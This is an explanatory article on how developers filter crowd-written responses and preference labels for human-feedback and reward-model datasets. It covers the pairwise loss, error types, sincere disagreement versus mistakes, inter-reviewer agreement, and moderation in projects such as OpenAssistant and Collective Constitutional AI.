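# Automatic filtering of crowdsourced responses for human-feedback datasets

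## How text written by crowd workers reaches a reward model

Crowdsourcing means splitting work into small tasks and offering them to many people over the internet. Some work for pay, on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Upwork, and others volunteer. AI developers use crowdsourcing to learn what people want from a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They collect the crowd's texts, judgements or both in a human-feedback dataset, which they use to train a model to do what people want.

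The best-known form of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores text by predicting how people would judge it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. The reward model replaces the crowd's judgments in that last step, so errors it learned from the crowd's data can pass into the finished system.

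Crowd workers and volunteers supply responses, which are texts written for a task, and labels, which are judgements about a text, such as a star rating or a choice between two texts. Software can at least check that a label is one of the few allowed options. Responses are free text, so a careless or copied one has the same format as a considered answer.

### What crowds write, and the routes into training

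Take an invented prompt (the text that sets the task): "Your neighbour's dog barks all night. What should you do?" Six invented responses come back:

1. "Talk to the neighbour and ask them to bring the dog inside at night"
2. "Your neighbour's dog barks all night"
3. "good nice good"
4. "Wear earplugs"
5. "Call the police"
6. "A calm talk with your neighbour may resolve the barking" (the worker pasted this from a chatbot)

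How a developer can use such texts depends on the task workers were given. Their responses are demonstrations if they had to write the answer an ideal assistant would give, and opinions if they had to say what they themselves think. In other tasks, workers write explanations, which give the reasons behind an answer, or critiques, which point out faults in somebody else's text. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback, that written feedback, unlike scores and rankings, can detail what is wrong with a text.

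The language model learns to reproduce demonstrations piece by piece, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and assembled roughly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. The demonstrations reached the reward model only indirectly. The team built the reward model from the fine-tuned language model and later shifted its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

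A response can also be one of two texts that people compare to say which they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, either a human or a language model can write the competing texts. In the large early projects, models wrote them. Ouyang's contractors ranked model outputs for the reward model's 33,000 prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers chat with a model and pick the better of two model replies at each turn. The workers' own messages still entered the reward model's training data as part of the conversation that both replies answered.

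Some developers may want to record people's values, meaning their opinions about what one should do. Such an opinion can reach a reward model once people rate it or choose between it and a different opinion. Filtering these responses needs more care, because an unusual answer may be what the dataset is meant to record. Developers can also use critiques without a reward model. In one method that Fernandes and colleagues describe, a language model rewrites its output in response to a written critique, and developers fine-tune the model on selected rewrites.

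Some of these routes now use less human writing. Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition of his book that model-generated text has largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He finds that the results are more mixed for preference data, and that leading laboratories still regard human preferences as a competitive advantage. People also still write prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

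### The pairwise loss

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's scores disagree with the human choice. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the following as the standard recipe. The developer takes a language model and fits it with an output that yields one number r, read off at the end of the text. For a prompt x, with one text that people chose and one that they rejected, the loss is

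loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each item a positive strength p and gives the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j as p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j). Minimising the loss therefore finds the scores that make the choices people made most probable.

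If a reward model gives both texts the same score, it assigns the human's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen text leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, they are 0.12 and 2.13. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen text, and the gradient with respect to that gap is proportional to one minus the probability. So when the model already ranks two texts correctly by 2 points, recording the choice backwards produces a gradient about seven times as large as recording it correctly.

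The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every text's score would not change the result. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" text is only better than the alternative shown with it, and both may be wrong.

Ranking places each text in several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs at a time, then split each ranking of K outputs into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The six responses about the dog would give 15 pairs, with each response in five of them, so one response that should not have been ranked would affect a third of the comparisons for that prompt.

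### OpenAssistant: volunteers on both sides

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) presents a large public dataset in which volunteers both wrote and judged the texts. More than 13,500 people took part. The release contains 161,443 messages, 8,576 of them synthetic, in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings.

The data form trees. A volunteer writes an opening prompt, others reply as the assistant, and others continue as the user, so each path from the root is one possible conversation. Each task on the website was to write a prompt, write a reply, label a message, or rank competing replies. Points and leaderboards rewarded participation, and many of the points for a reply came only after other volunteers had ranked it highly. Of 66,497 trees, 10,968 were completed, and most of the rest contain only an opening prompt.

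Because people rank replies differently, the project merged several rankings of the same replies into one. The appendix of *OpenAssistant Conversations* explains the method with three voters, two who prefer A to B to C and one who prefers B to A to C. The method counts every pairwise victory and accepts the largest first, skipping any that would create a cycle. The merged order is A, B, C, which does not record the one vote for B over A. The project also had rules to limit personal views in the replies themselves. When asked for an opinion, a volunteer playing the assistant had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant.

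Köpf's team then trained reward models with the pairwise loss on these human-written replies, which few published projects have done. For a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the rating on a test judged by language models from 979 to 1,068, but the score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspect that the data partly explains these mixed results, since Ouyang's reward models had learned from rankings of the model's own outputs. They did not test this, but it fits Lambert's advice to collect preferences on text from the model being trained or a closely related one.

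The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction, as a reward model that works well on machine-written text may be inaccurate on text that a crowd writes. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on model-written replies, then tested them on pairs that researchers had written by hand. In the worst case, the models scored a fluent but subtly inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

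### Where a filter can act, and what it can do

A filter is a rule or model that decides whether to keep a response, remove it or send it to a person. The earliest it can run is while the worker is still typing in the form. *PreCog* (Nilforoshan, Wang and Wu, 2017) presents a system for this stage. The software applies simple checks to simple fields, such as requiring an age between 0 and 100. For longer text, it divides a draft into passages by topic. A statistical model, trained on earlier documents labeled for quality, predicts the quality of each passage from features such as readability and informativeness. The software then searches for the changes in those features most likely to lift a weak passage into the high-quality class, and shows the writer matching advice.

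In experiments on Mechanical Turk, the system produced at least twice as many high-quality documents as collection without feedback on the same budget, and raised text quality by 14.3% on average. The documents were product reviews and profiles of rental hosts, and none were used to train a reward model. Reviews also suit the method unusually well, because shoppers have already voted on which ones are helpful. A dataset of opinions starts without such votes, and advice to add detail could change what workers say as well as how well they say it. OpenAssistant gave cruder feedback through a progress bar under the input field, which encouraged longer messages even though the project's written guidelines asked for concise replies.

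A filter can judge responses one at a time after they are submitted. In a conversation, removing one message can mean losing others. When OpenAssistant removed a message, it also had to remove every reply beneath it, regardless of quality.

Another option is to judge the worker. Ouyang's team gave candidates a screening test before hiring them, mainly to find people who could recognize harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The screened workers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when labelling model outputs, while a separate group of contractors who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test did not produce greater agreement. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers supplied some 80% of their early data, and chose whom to keep by reading samples of their dialogue. They conjectured that people who write well also judge well.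 The company's researchers and its crowd workers were later found to agree only about 63% of the time, which gives the conjecture little support, though the researchers' choices were not necessarily correct either. Judging workers is quick, but one mistaken ban can remove hundreds of good responses that come from the same person and may share a point of view.

A filter can also remove a comparison pair while keeping both texts in the collection. Bai's team dropped every pair for which the worker had expressed the weakest available preference and treated the remaining pairs equally. This discards both careless clicks and honest close calls. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 developers instead kept information about preference strength by subtracting a margin inside the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap between the scores. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing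 diminishing returns.

At any of these points, a filter can take less drastic action than removing a text. It can flag the text for a person to review, relabel it (for a pair, by swapping the chosen and rejected sides), or give it less weight by multiplying its loss by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is equivalent to removal. The best action depends on how the text is used in training. "good nice good" is harmful as a demonstration because the model would learn to imitate it. On the rejected side of a comparison, it does little damage and may provide some useful training signal until the gap in scores is so wide that the loss is close to zero. OpenAssistant's guidelines accordingly instructed volunteers to keep labelling a message even when it was spam.

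### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter's precision is the share of removed responses that were bad, and its recall is the share of bad responses that it removed. Removing a response that should have stayed is called a false rejection, so a filter with 80% precision makes one false rejection in every five removals. Opinions have no known correct answer, so a human verdict, called a reference judgement, determines which responses count as bad.

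Precision also depends on the share of responses that are bad. If a filter removes 80% of bad responses and 5% of good ones, then from 1,000 responses of which 200 are bad, it removes 160 bad and 40 good, a precision of 80%. If only 40 of the 1,000 are bad, it removes 32 bad and 48 good. Recall is still 80%, but precision falls to 40%, so most of the responses it removes are good.

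## Bad responses, mistakes and sincere disagreement

Precision and recall depend on which responses count as bad, and a response can go wrong in several ways. The table below sorts these ways by what the worker did, with invented answers to the question about the neighbour's barking dog as examples.

| Kind | What the worker did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Filled the box with anything, to collect the payment | "good nice good" |
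| Copying | Submitted text from the prompt, another worker, a website or a chatbot | "Your neighbour's dog barks all night" |
| Off-topic text | Wrote about something else | "My sister has two cats" |
| Misunderstanding | Tried to do the task, but answered a different question | "Dogs bark because they are lonely" |
| Slip | Knew what to write and made an error in writing it | "Ask them to bring the dog outside at night" |
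| Sabotage | Tried to damage the dataset or the model | "Give the dog some chocolate to calm it down" |
| Sincere disagreement | Thought about the question and gave an answer that most people would not | "Call the police" |

These kinds of bad response overlap. "Off topic" describes the text, while the other labels describe how someone came to write it. An off-topic response may be spam, a misunderstanding, or an answer pasted into the wrong box by mistake. A worker may also copy a text because they sincerely agree with it.

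Knowing the cause of a bad response helps a developer decide what else to check. A spammer's other responses are probably spam too. A misunderstanding often runs through all of one worker's answers, and if many workers share it, the instructions are probably unclear. One slip gives little reason to doubt the rest of a person's work. Saboteurs have a motive to make their text look ordinary, so a filter designed to detect low effort will tend to miss them. Sincere disagreement is not a fault, and removing it from a dataset of opinions is a false rejection.

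### The same words from different workers

Suppose 100 workers answer the question about the dog and ten of them write "Call the police". Seven mean it, perhaps because they think the neighbour would ignore them. The other three were in a hurry and typed the first thing that came to mind. The ten answers are identical, so a filter that uses only the text has to keep or remove all ten. Removing them gives three correct removals and seven false rejections, a precision of 30%. If the filter keeps them, 10% of workers appear to favour calling the police, when the share among the 97 who thought about the question is about 7%.

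The difference between a hurried answer and a sincere one with the same wording matters to a developer who wants to know how common an opinion is, but hardly matters to one who just wants text for a model to imitate.

Records of how annotators (people who supply labels) behave while they work can help a little in telling careless answers from sincere disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading behaviour as they chose between two texts. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the texts at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Switching takes effort, so haste cannot explain all of the disagreement. A filter that removed dissenting labels as careless would therefore remove some that people had hesitated over.

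The advice about chocolate is easier to deal with than "Call the police" because it includes a factual claim that anyone can check. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, so a developer can remove the response without determining whether the worker wanted to plant bad advice or simply didn't know.

### The case for cleaning, premise by premise

The usual argument for removing bad data has three premises: good and bad data are two separate populations; an item that deviates from the rest comes from the bad one; and removing it brings the dataset closer to what people want. The formal version treats the dataset as a mixture:

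observed data = (1 − a) × good data + a × bad data

In a statistical contamination model, a is the share of bad responses. If a is 0.2, a perfect filter removes a fifth of the responses and keeps the good population.

**Are there two populations?** Anyone can split a dataset this way once they have decided what to call bad, so the formula is not evidence that two populations exist. An agreement rate is not evidence either, because opposite explanations can fit the same rate. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement for preference labels on model-written text. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each person finds it independently with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.63 when p is about 0.755, so everybody is wrong about a quarter of the time. But agreement would also be 63% if nobody made mistakes and different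 standards led two people to different answers on 37% of comparisons. The project let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so their standards could easily have differed.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a model of labelling that does without the two populations. In words, it is:

label = f( shared meaning + personal reading, difficulty of the item, annotator's habits, passing noise )

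The shared meaning is what people in general take the item to mean, and the personal reading is how one annotator consistently differs from it. Habits include being strict or lenient, and passing noise includes things like tiredness. In this model, a careful person produces both good and bad labels, and everyone makes errors on difficult items. Some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, but the bad ones don't form a separate group that a filter could find.

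In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that the items annotators disagreed on most when rating replies were mostly different from those they disagreed on most when choosing between replies. If some items were simply bad, people should struggle with the same ones in both formats. The study used 720 pairs of model-written replies from Anthropic's dataset. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate course rated single replies from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two replies in each pair, with two people judging every item. Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the overlap between the two sets of most disputed items was only 0.25, and the amount of disagreement on an item in one format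 had a correlation of just 0.2 with the amount in the other.

Part of that mismatch must be chance, because two people per item give a rough measure of how disputed it is. Still, a filter that removed "ambiguous" items would have removed largely different ones depending on which form the annotators filled in. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the most disputed items, kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.72. They took this as a sign that the remaining data was high quality, but deleting disagreements raises agreement whether or not the disagreements were mistakes. The annotators were not very consistent with themselves either. The preference implied by a person's two ratings matched the one they stated directly 60% of the time, about the same as the 59% agreement between two different people in the preference task.

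A defender of cleaning can reply that the mixture only has to be a useful approximation. It is useful for spam, because a worker who writes "good nice good" is mostly ignoring the question and will probably spam again. The approximation is worse for slips, which careful people also make, and it fails for sincere disagreement, which by definition belongs to the good population.

The most detailed evidence on whether a deviating response is a bad one comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). The study used the popular preference dataset from Bai's team, so its evidence also concerns labels on model-written text. For each pair, eight highly ranked reward models judged which reply was better, and the study counted how many agreed with the human label. None agreed for 7.11% of the labels, and one to three agreed for another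 18.66%. Together these make up just over 25% of the dataset. The share was higher for harmlessness labels (39%) than for helpfulness labels (21%).

To find out why, the team drew 40 pairs from each of four groups: those where none, one to three, four to seven, or all eight models agreed with the label. Three new annotators judged each pair and explained their judgements. Unlike the original workers, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". From the difficult cases, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

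| Source | No model agreed with the label | Both replies were bad | New annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both replies | 9% | 36% | 4% |

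In one mislabelled example, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The original worker preferred a reply that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. A subjective question might ask for travel tips, with one reply recommending shopping and the other a zoo. People can disagree because they use different criteria, such as when one values a direct answer and another values a follow-up question. They can also have different thresholds, such as when both notice the same weakness but only one thinks it is serious.

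The 25% figure is therefore not an error rate. In the group where no model agreed with the label, the 64% covers only pairs where most of the new annotators also opposed the original choice. Clear mistakes in that group would thus make up at most about 4.6% of the whole dataset, and even this estimate is extrapolated from 40 pairs. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling explained almost none of the cases. The original form contributed to the "both are bad" cases by requiring workers to choose one of the two replies.

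Annotators also apply different thresholds when labeling hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators had marked the words that justified their label. Most pairs of annotators who gave a post different labels had marked substantially overlapping words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. Those annotators had evidently read the post and noticed the same thing, so misreading is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. The data do not show whether their thresholds came from cultural background or personal habit.

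Deviation is still useful evidence, as the 64% shows, and a developer can treat it as a reason to look again. For example, *CEI* (2026), a test of how well models understand implied meaning, had a trained reviewer look at the scenarios with low agreement, which were 47 of the 300.

### Asking people for their reasons

A more direct way to separate error from disagreement is to ask the person who gave the answer. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the pairs with names removed and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as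 an error if none of the annotators who chose it upheld their own reason for it.

One text in the dataset says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators compared it with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradicts" because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two others chose "neither" because the text gives only the lowest price. When the first annotator saw the reasons again, they rejected their own, so the label is an error. Two of the other three annotators accepted that reason, so a vote among those three would have kept the label.

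The annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) that they judged to be their own mistakes. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement remained. Weber-Genzel's team had drawn the items from a collection known for disagreement, so the rates would probably be lower elsewhere.

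These data also allow a direct test of whether deviating items are bad. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the top 100, 42 were errors, almost three times the 15 or so expected in a random order. But a filter that removed those 100 labels would have wrongly removed 58. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen a label did worse, with 35 errors in the top 100. Ranking by how the other annotators judged the reasons given for each label found 47, and GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46.

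*VariErr NLI* is unusually relevant to filtering human-written responses because its annotators' reasons are themselves such responses. Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, while a majority of the other annotators upheld 82.8%. Of the reasons for "neither" that at least one person rejected, 60% were rejected only by other annotators and still upheld by their writers. But the annotators were three or so trained students and a researcher, all working carefully for many hours, so the study provides little evidence about spam or sabotage. Asking for reasons is also less effective when people had none, since a careless worker can invent one afterwards.

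When Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data, the results depended on how they defined an error. Compared with clear items, ambiguous ones had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of receiving a label that the annotator later rejected. Annotators seem to have stood by their own reading of an unclear text even when others read it differently. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the team identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

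Other projects have since asked annotators to reconsider their answers. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators revisited their disagreements over what 47 toxic Reddit comments implied. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and recognised that some different answers were both correct, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts check a text for factual errors, read comments on it from earlier annotators or a language model, and then revise their own judgement. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the labels and reasons from *VariErr NLI* to train models that reproduce how individual annotators explain themselves.

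Removing errors can make a dataset a worse guide to people's judgments. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) removed the errors that the *VariErr NLI* annotators had identified in their own work. They trained two small language models on the labels before and after removal, and tested how well each predicted the spread of labels that 100 crowd workers had given to other items. Removal increased the KL divergence between the predictions and the crowd's distribution from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models.

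The result does not prove that the errors were valuable. The crowd's distribution includes its mistakes, so moving away from it may sometimes be an improvement. Zuo and colleagues also gave equal weight to every label left on an item, so removing one of two labels turned an even split into certainty. But they found a similar conflict when they removed labels that language models had judged to be errors. Label accuracy, measured by F1, improved in all 24 runs, but the distance from the crowd's distribution shrank in only one. "What people want" can mean the most popular answer or the range of answers people give, and removing the same labels can help with one but not the other.

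### Random and systematic error

Whether removal is worth the risk also depends on the kind of error. Take two texts, A and B, where 90% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model should learn a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now suppose that a random 20% of labels are the wrong way round. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and the learned gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The reward model is less sure of itself, but it still ranks A above B.

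More generally, if a share p prefers A and a share f of labels is flipped at random, the observed share q satisfies

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the response most people prefer is still expected to get most of the labels, but confirming its lead takes more data. If 55% of people prefer A, about 400 labels are enough to put the lead two standard errors above an even split. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the expected share for A falls to 53%, and the same test takes about 1,100 labels. A developer can therefore deal with this kind of noise by collecting nearly three times as many labels, without removing any.

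Systematic errors do not average out, because they push in the same direction. Suppose that 60% of people prefer "Wear earplugs" to the longer "A calm talk with your neighbour may resolve the barking", and that a fifth of the labels come from workers who always pick the longer text. In the mixture formula, a is 0.2, so the observed share for the earplugs is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. The learned gap changes from +0.41 to −0.08, which reverses the order. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order. If the same fifth had chosen by coin toss, the share would have been 0.58 and the order would have stayed the same.

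A larger true majority can withstand more systematic error. The order reverses once a exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is 44% when 90% of people prefer A, 17% when 60% do, and 9% when 55% do. Close questions are therefore the most vulnerable to systematic error, and sincere disagreement is also most common on them.

A worker can make the same error consistently and still add what looks like random noise to the dataset. Bai's team asked workers to choose the better reply in one task and the more harmful reply in another. Anyone who confused the two instructions would have reversed every label they gave. If a fifth of the workers did this and the pairs were assigned at random, the effect would be the same as flipping 20% of the labels at random. A preference for long texts is more dangerous because every worker who has it favours the same kind of text.

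A filter can add a systematic error. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A and 10% prefer response B. If the filter removes the 10% of labels for B as mistakes, the observed share for A becomes 100%. The reward model's training loss on this comparison then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, and no finite gap minimizes it.

These calculations all concern labels. Random errors in demonstrations don't get corrected the same way, because there is no majority to outvote a bad demonstration. If a fifth of the demonstrations are spam, a model that fits them perfectly will write spam about a fifth of the time, even if it is trained on many more from the same source.

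## Manual review

Manual review is the most direct way to find bad responses. A person reads each response and decides whether to keep it. That decision is itself a label, so reviewers can make mistakes, misread the instructions or sincerely disagree, like any other annotator.

### From written criteria to a verdict

A review starts with written criteria. For *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) collected explanations of unlikely events from workers on Mechanical Turk. In one example, the worker has to explain why Cameron wants to stay and eat more after trying sushi and disliking it. The reviewers checked whether an explanation made the outcome more likely, followed naturally from the story and left few gaps, even if they would have explained it differently. Criteria for opinions can follow the same pattern. Reviewers who are asked "Does this answer the question?"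 rather than "Is this good advice?" are less likely to remove "Call the police" as advice about a barking dog just because they disagree with it.

Asking about different faults separately also helps. OpenAssistant's volunteers answered separate questions about spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the website automatically removed a message once several people had flagged it as spam. Messages flagged for hate speech or personal information went to a human moderator, and the project stored the quality ratings for later use.

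The next step is a pilot, a small trial that tests both the criteria and the instructions given to workers. Hu and Strout (2018), in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd*, show why the instructions need testing. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to suggest stereotypes that might bias a collection of images, and flagged every response shorter than three words as suspicious. This flagged 85 of 522 responses (16%). But the instructions hadn't said that suggestions should be scenes a photograph could show. After Hu and Strout explained this and added examples, the share fell to 5.4% of 888 responses. The second total seems to include the explanations that workers now had to write beside each suggestion, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, some workers in the first round probably gave short responses because they were confused, not lazy.

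The three-word rule also wrongly flagged "Dumb blonde", which names a stereotype, and passed "I WANT A CLASS TYPE", which is irrelevant. Hu and Strout concluded that a person still had to read the responses, though they doubted that this could work for thousands of them. They accepted every response and then searched for useful suggestions. Even after reading a response, they often could not tell whether the worker was unwilling to do the task or unequipped for it. One worker pointed out that films show huskies as wolves. The researchers first thought this was useless, then realised that it was the kind of unexpected idea they had asked for.

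After the pilot, the developer decides whether to read every response or only a sample. Two reviewers then judge each selected response without seeing each other's verdicts, resolve any disagreements, and allow the worker to appeal.

### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, read the same 100 responses:

| | B keeps | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 80 | 6 |
| A rejects | 6 | 8 |

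They agree on 88 of the 100, a raw agreement of 0.88. That sounds high, but both reviewers keep most responses, so they would often agree even if they ignored the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer keeps 86% of responses and rejects 14%. If they chose independently at random at those rates, they would agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76. Their observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50, or half of the possible improvement over chance.

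The practical problem is that B confirms only 8 of A's 14 rejections. Measured against B's verdicts, A has 57% precision and 57% recall. A developer who scores an automatic filter against B alone should compare its results with those figures rather than with 100%. Kappa also cannot be used to determine which reviewer is right when they disagree.

The same 88% raw agreement would be stronger evidence of reliable review if bad responses were more common. If, out of 100 responses, both reviewers kept 44, both rejected 44, and each rejected 6 that the other kept, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76. Each reviewer would also have rejected 88% of the responses the other rejected. Reports of kappa should therefore include the full table of both reviewers' decisions.

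The two reviewers disagree on 12 responses, so the filter removes 8 responses if both must reject and 20 if one rejection is enough. Keeping the disputed responses is usually safer in a dataset of opinions, where a false rejection deletes somebody's view. For demonstrations, which the model will imitate, wrongly removing a response may do less harm than wrongly keeping one. A third reviewer can break the tie, or the two can discuss the case. They should record their first verdicts before they talk, because agreement measured after they reach consensus is always perfect.

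Kappa values around 0.5 are not unusual for judgements about free text. Zhao and colleagues reported 0.43 to 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two people, when workers chose the better of two explanations. However, those are preference labels, and workers could also choose either of two kinds of tie.

Kappa suits verdicts such as "keep" and "reject", but it can mislead when reviewers highlight parts of a text. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, had people highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question. They found that kappa could indicate poor agreement even when the highlights visibly overlapped. They instead measured agreement by dividing the length of text that everyone had highlighted by the length that anyone had highlighted. Three trained experts scored only 0.25 on this measure. The study used existing passages,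 but reviewers who highlight faults in crowd workers' responses could have the same problem.

### Removing one response or everything a worker wrote

Reading a few responses from each worker is much faster than reading them all. Before collecting explanations, Zhao and colleagues gave 520 workers a paid test with five stories. Three of the researchers graded the answers, and the 204 people who wrote at least three good explanations passed. During collection, the team sampled one explanation per worker from each batch and sent individual feedback to those who had broken the rules. The team disqualified 22 workers for writing more than two low-quality explanations out of five sampled at random, and deleted all their explanations. It also used automatic checks, including one that tested relevance with the language model GPT-2.

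The rule of five catches workers who write mostly bad text, but it is unreliable for workers who write a mix of good and bad text. The table gives the chance that a worker fails the rule, assuming the reviewers judge every sampled explanation correctly.

| Share of the worker's explanations that are bad | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

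A worker whose explanations are 60% bad has about a one in three chance of keeping all of them in the dataset. A worker whose explanations are 40% bad has about the same chance of losing all of them, including the 60% that are good. The finished dataset has 41,711 crowd-written explanations from 156 workers, an average of about 270 each. Removing a worker with that many explanations, 40% of them bad, would discard about 160 good ones. Repeating the test makes failure more likely. Someone who writes 20% bad explanations has a 6% chance of failing a single test, but a 45% chance of failing at least once in ten rounds.

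Removing a worker makes most sense for spam, and less when quality varies within one person's work. Hu and Strout selected the 44 respondents who gave the best suggestions in their first questionnaire, but even these respondents often gave one good suggestion and two poor ones. One person suggested a woman feeding a baby, which was a usable stereotype, and "A Bird sheltering her babies", which was not. A compromise is to use the sample to choose whose work a reviewer reads in full.

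OpenAssistant's moderators could delete a single message or everything by one user. To help them decide where to look, a "Trollboard" ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. This directs moderators' limited time towards probable trolls, but a volunteer with unpopular views can also collect down-votes, so a high rank justifies reading a user's messages but not deleting them.

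*OpenAssistant Conversations* compares the toxicity scores that a program gave to 3,422 deleted messages and 71,359 retained ones. The average score was 4.6% for deleted messages and 1.0% for retained ones, which the project took as evidence that moderation worked. The comparison shows that moderation removed more toxic text than random deletion would have, but it doesn't measure the precision or recall of the review, because moderators also deleted messages for other reasons, such as factual mistakes, and had to delete acceptable replies beneath a deleted message. Because the average score among deleted messages was so low, a toxicity filter could not have replaced the moderators.

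### Moderating the public's rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The team turned the rules into principles, and a language model judged which of two texts fitted a principle better. Those judgements helped to train a preference model (another name for a reward model).

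In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe several measures they took before moderation. Pilots had produced off-topic text, so the team admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The team also supplied 21 example statements and required participants to cast 30 votes before writing their own. Moderation still removed all but 275 of the 1,127 statements that the 1,002 participants contributed.

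According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project did the moderating alone, using criteria set in advance. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about product features rather than values. They removed three quarters of the statements, but this doesn't mean that three quarters were bad, because the removals included duplicates.

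When possible, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Rewriting preserves an opinion that is only badly phrased, but the reviewer has to guess correctly what the writer meant.

Other removals were harder to defend as tidying. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" and a statement that the AI should be up to date with current events, because changing a model's principles could not give it those abilities. A model that can search the web already has part of the second ability, so that statement could pass the same criterion today. The moderators also removed a proposal to restrict access for people with a criminal record. That is a sincere view about who should use the technology, even if it is not a rule for what a chatbot should write. Anthropic acknowledged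 that "reasonable people can disagree" with such decisions.

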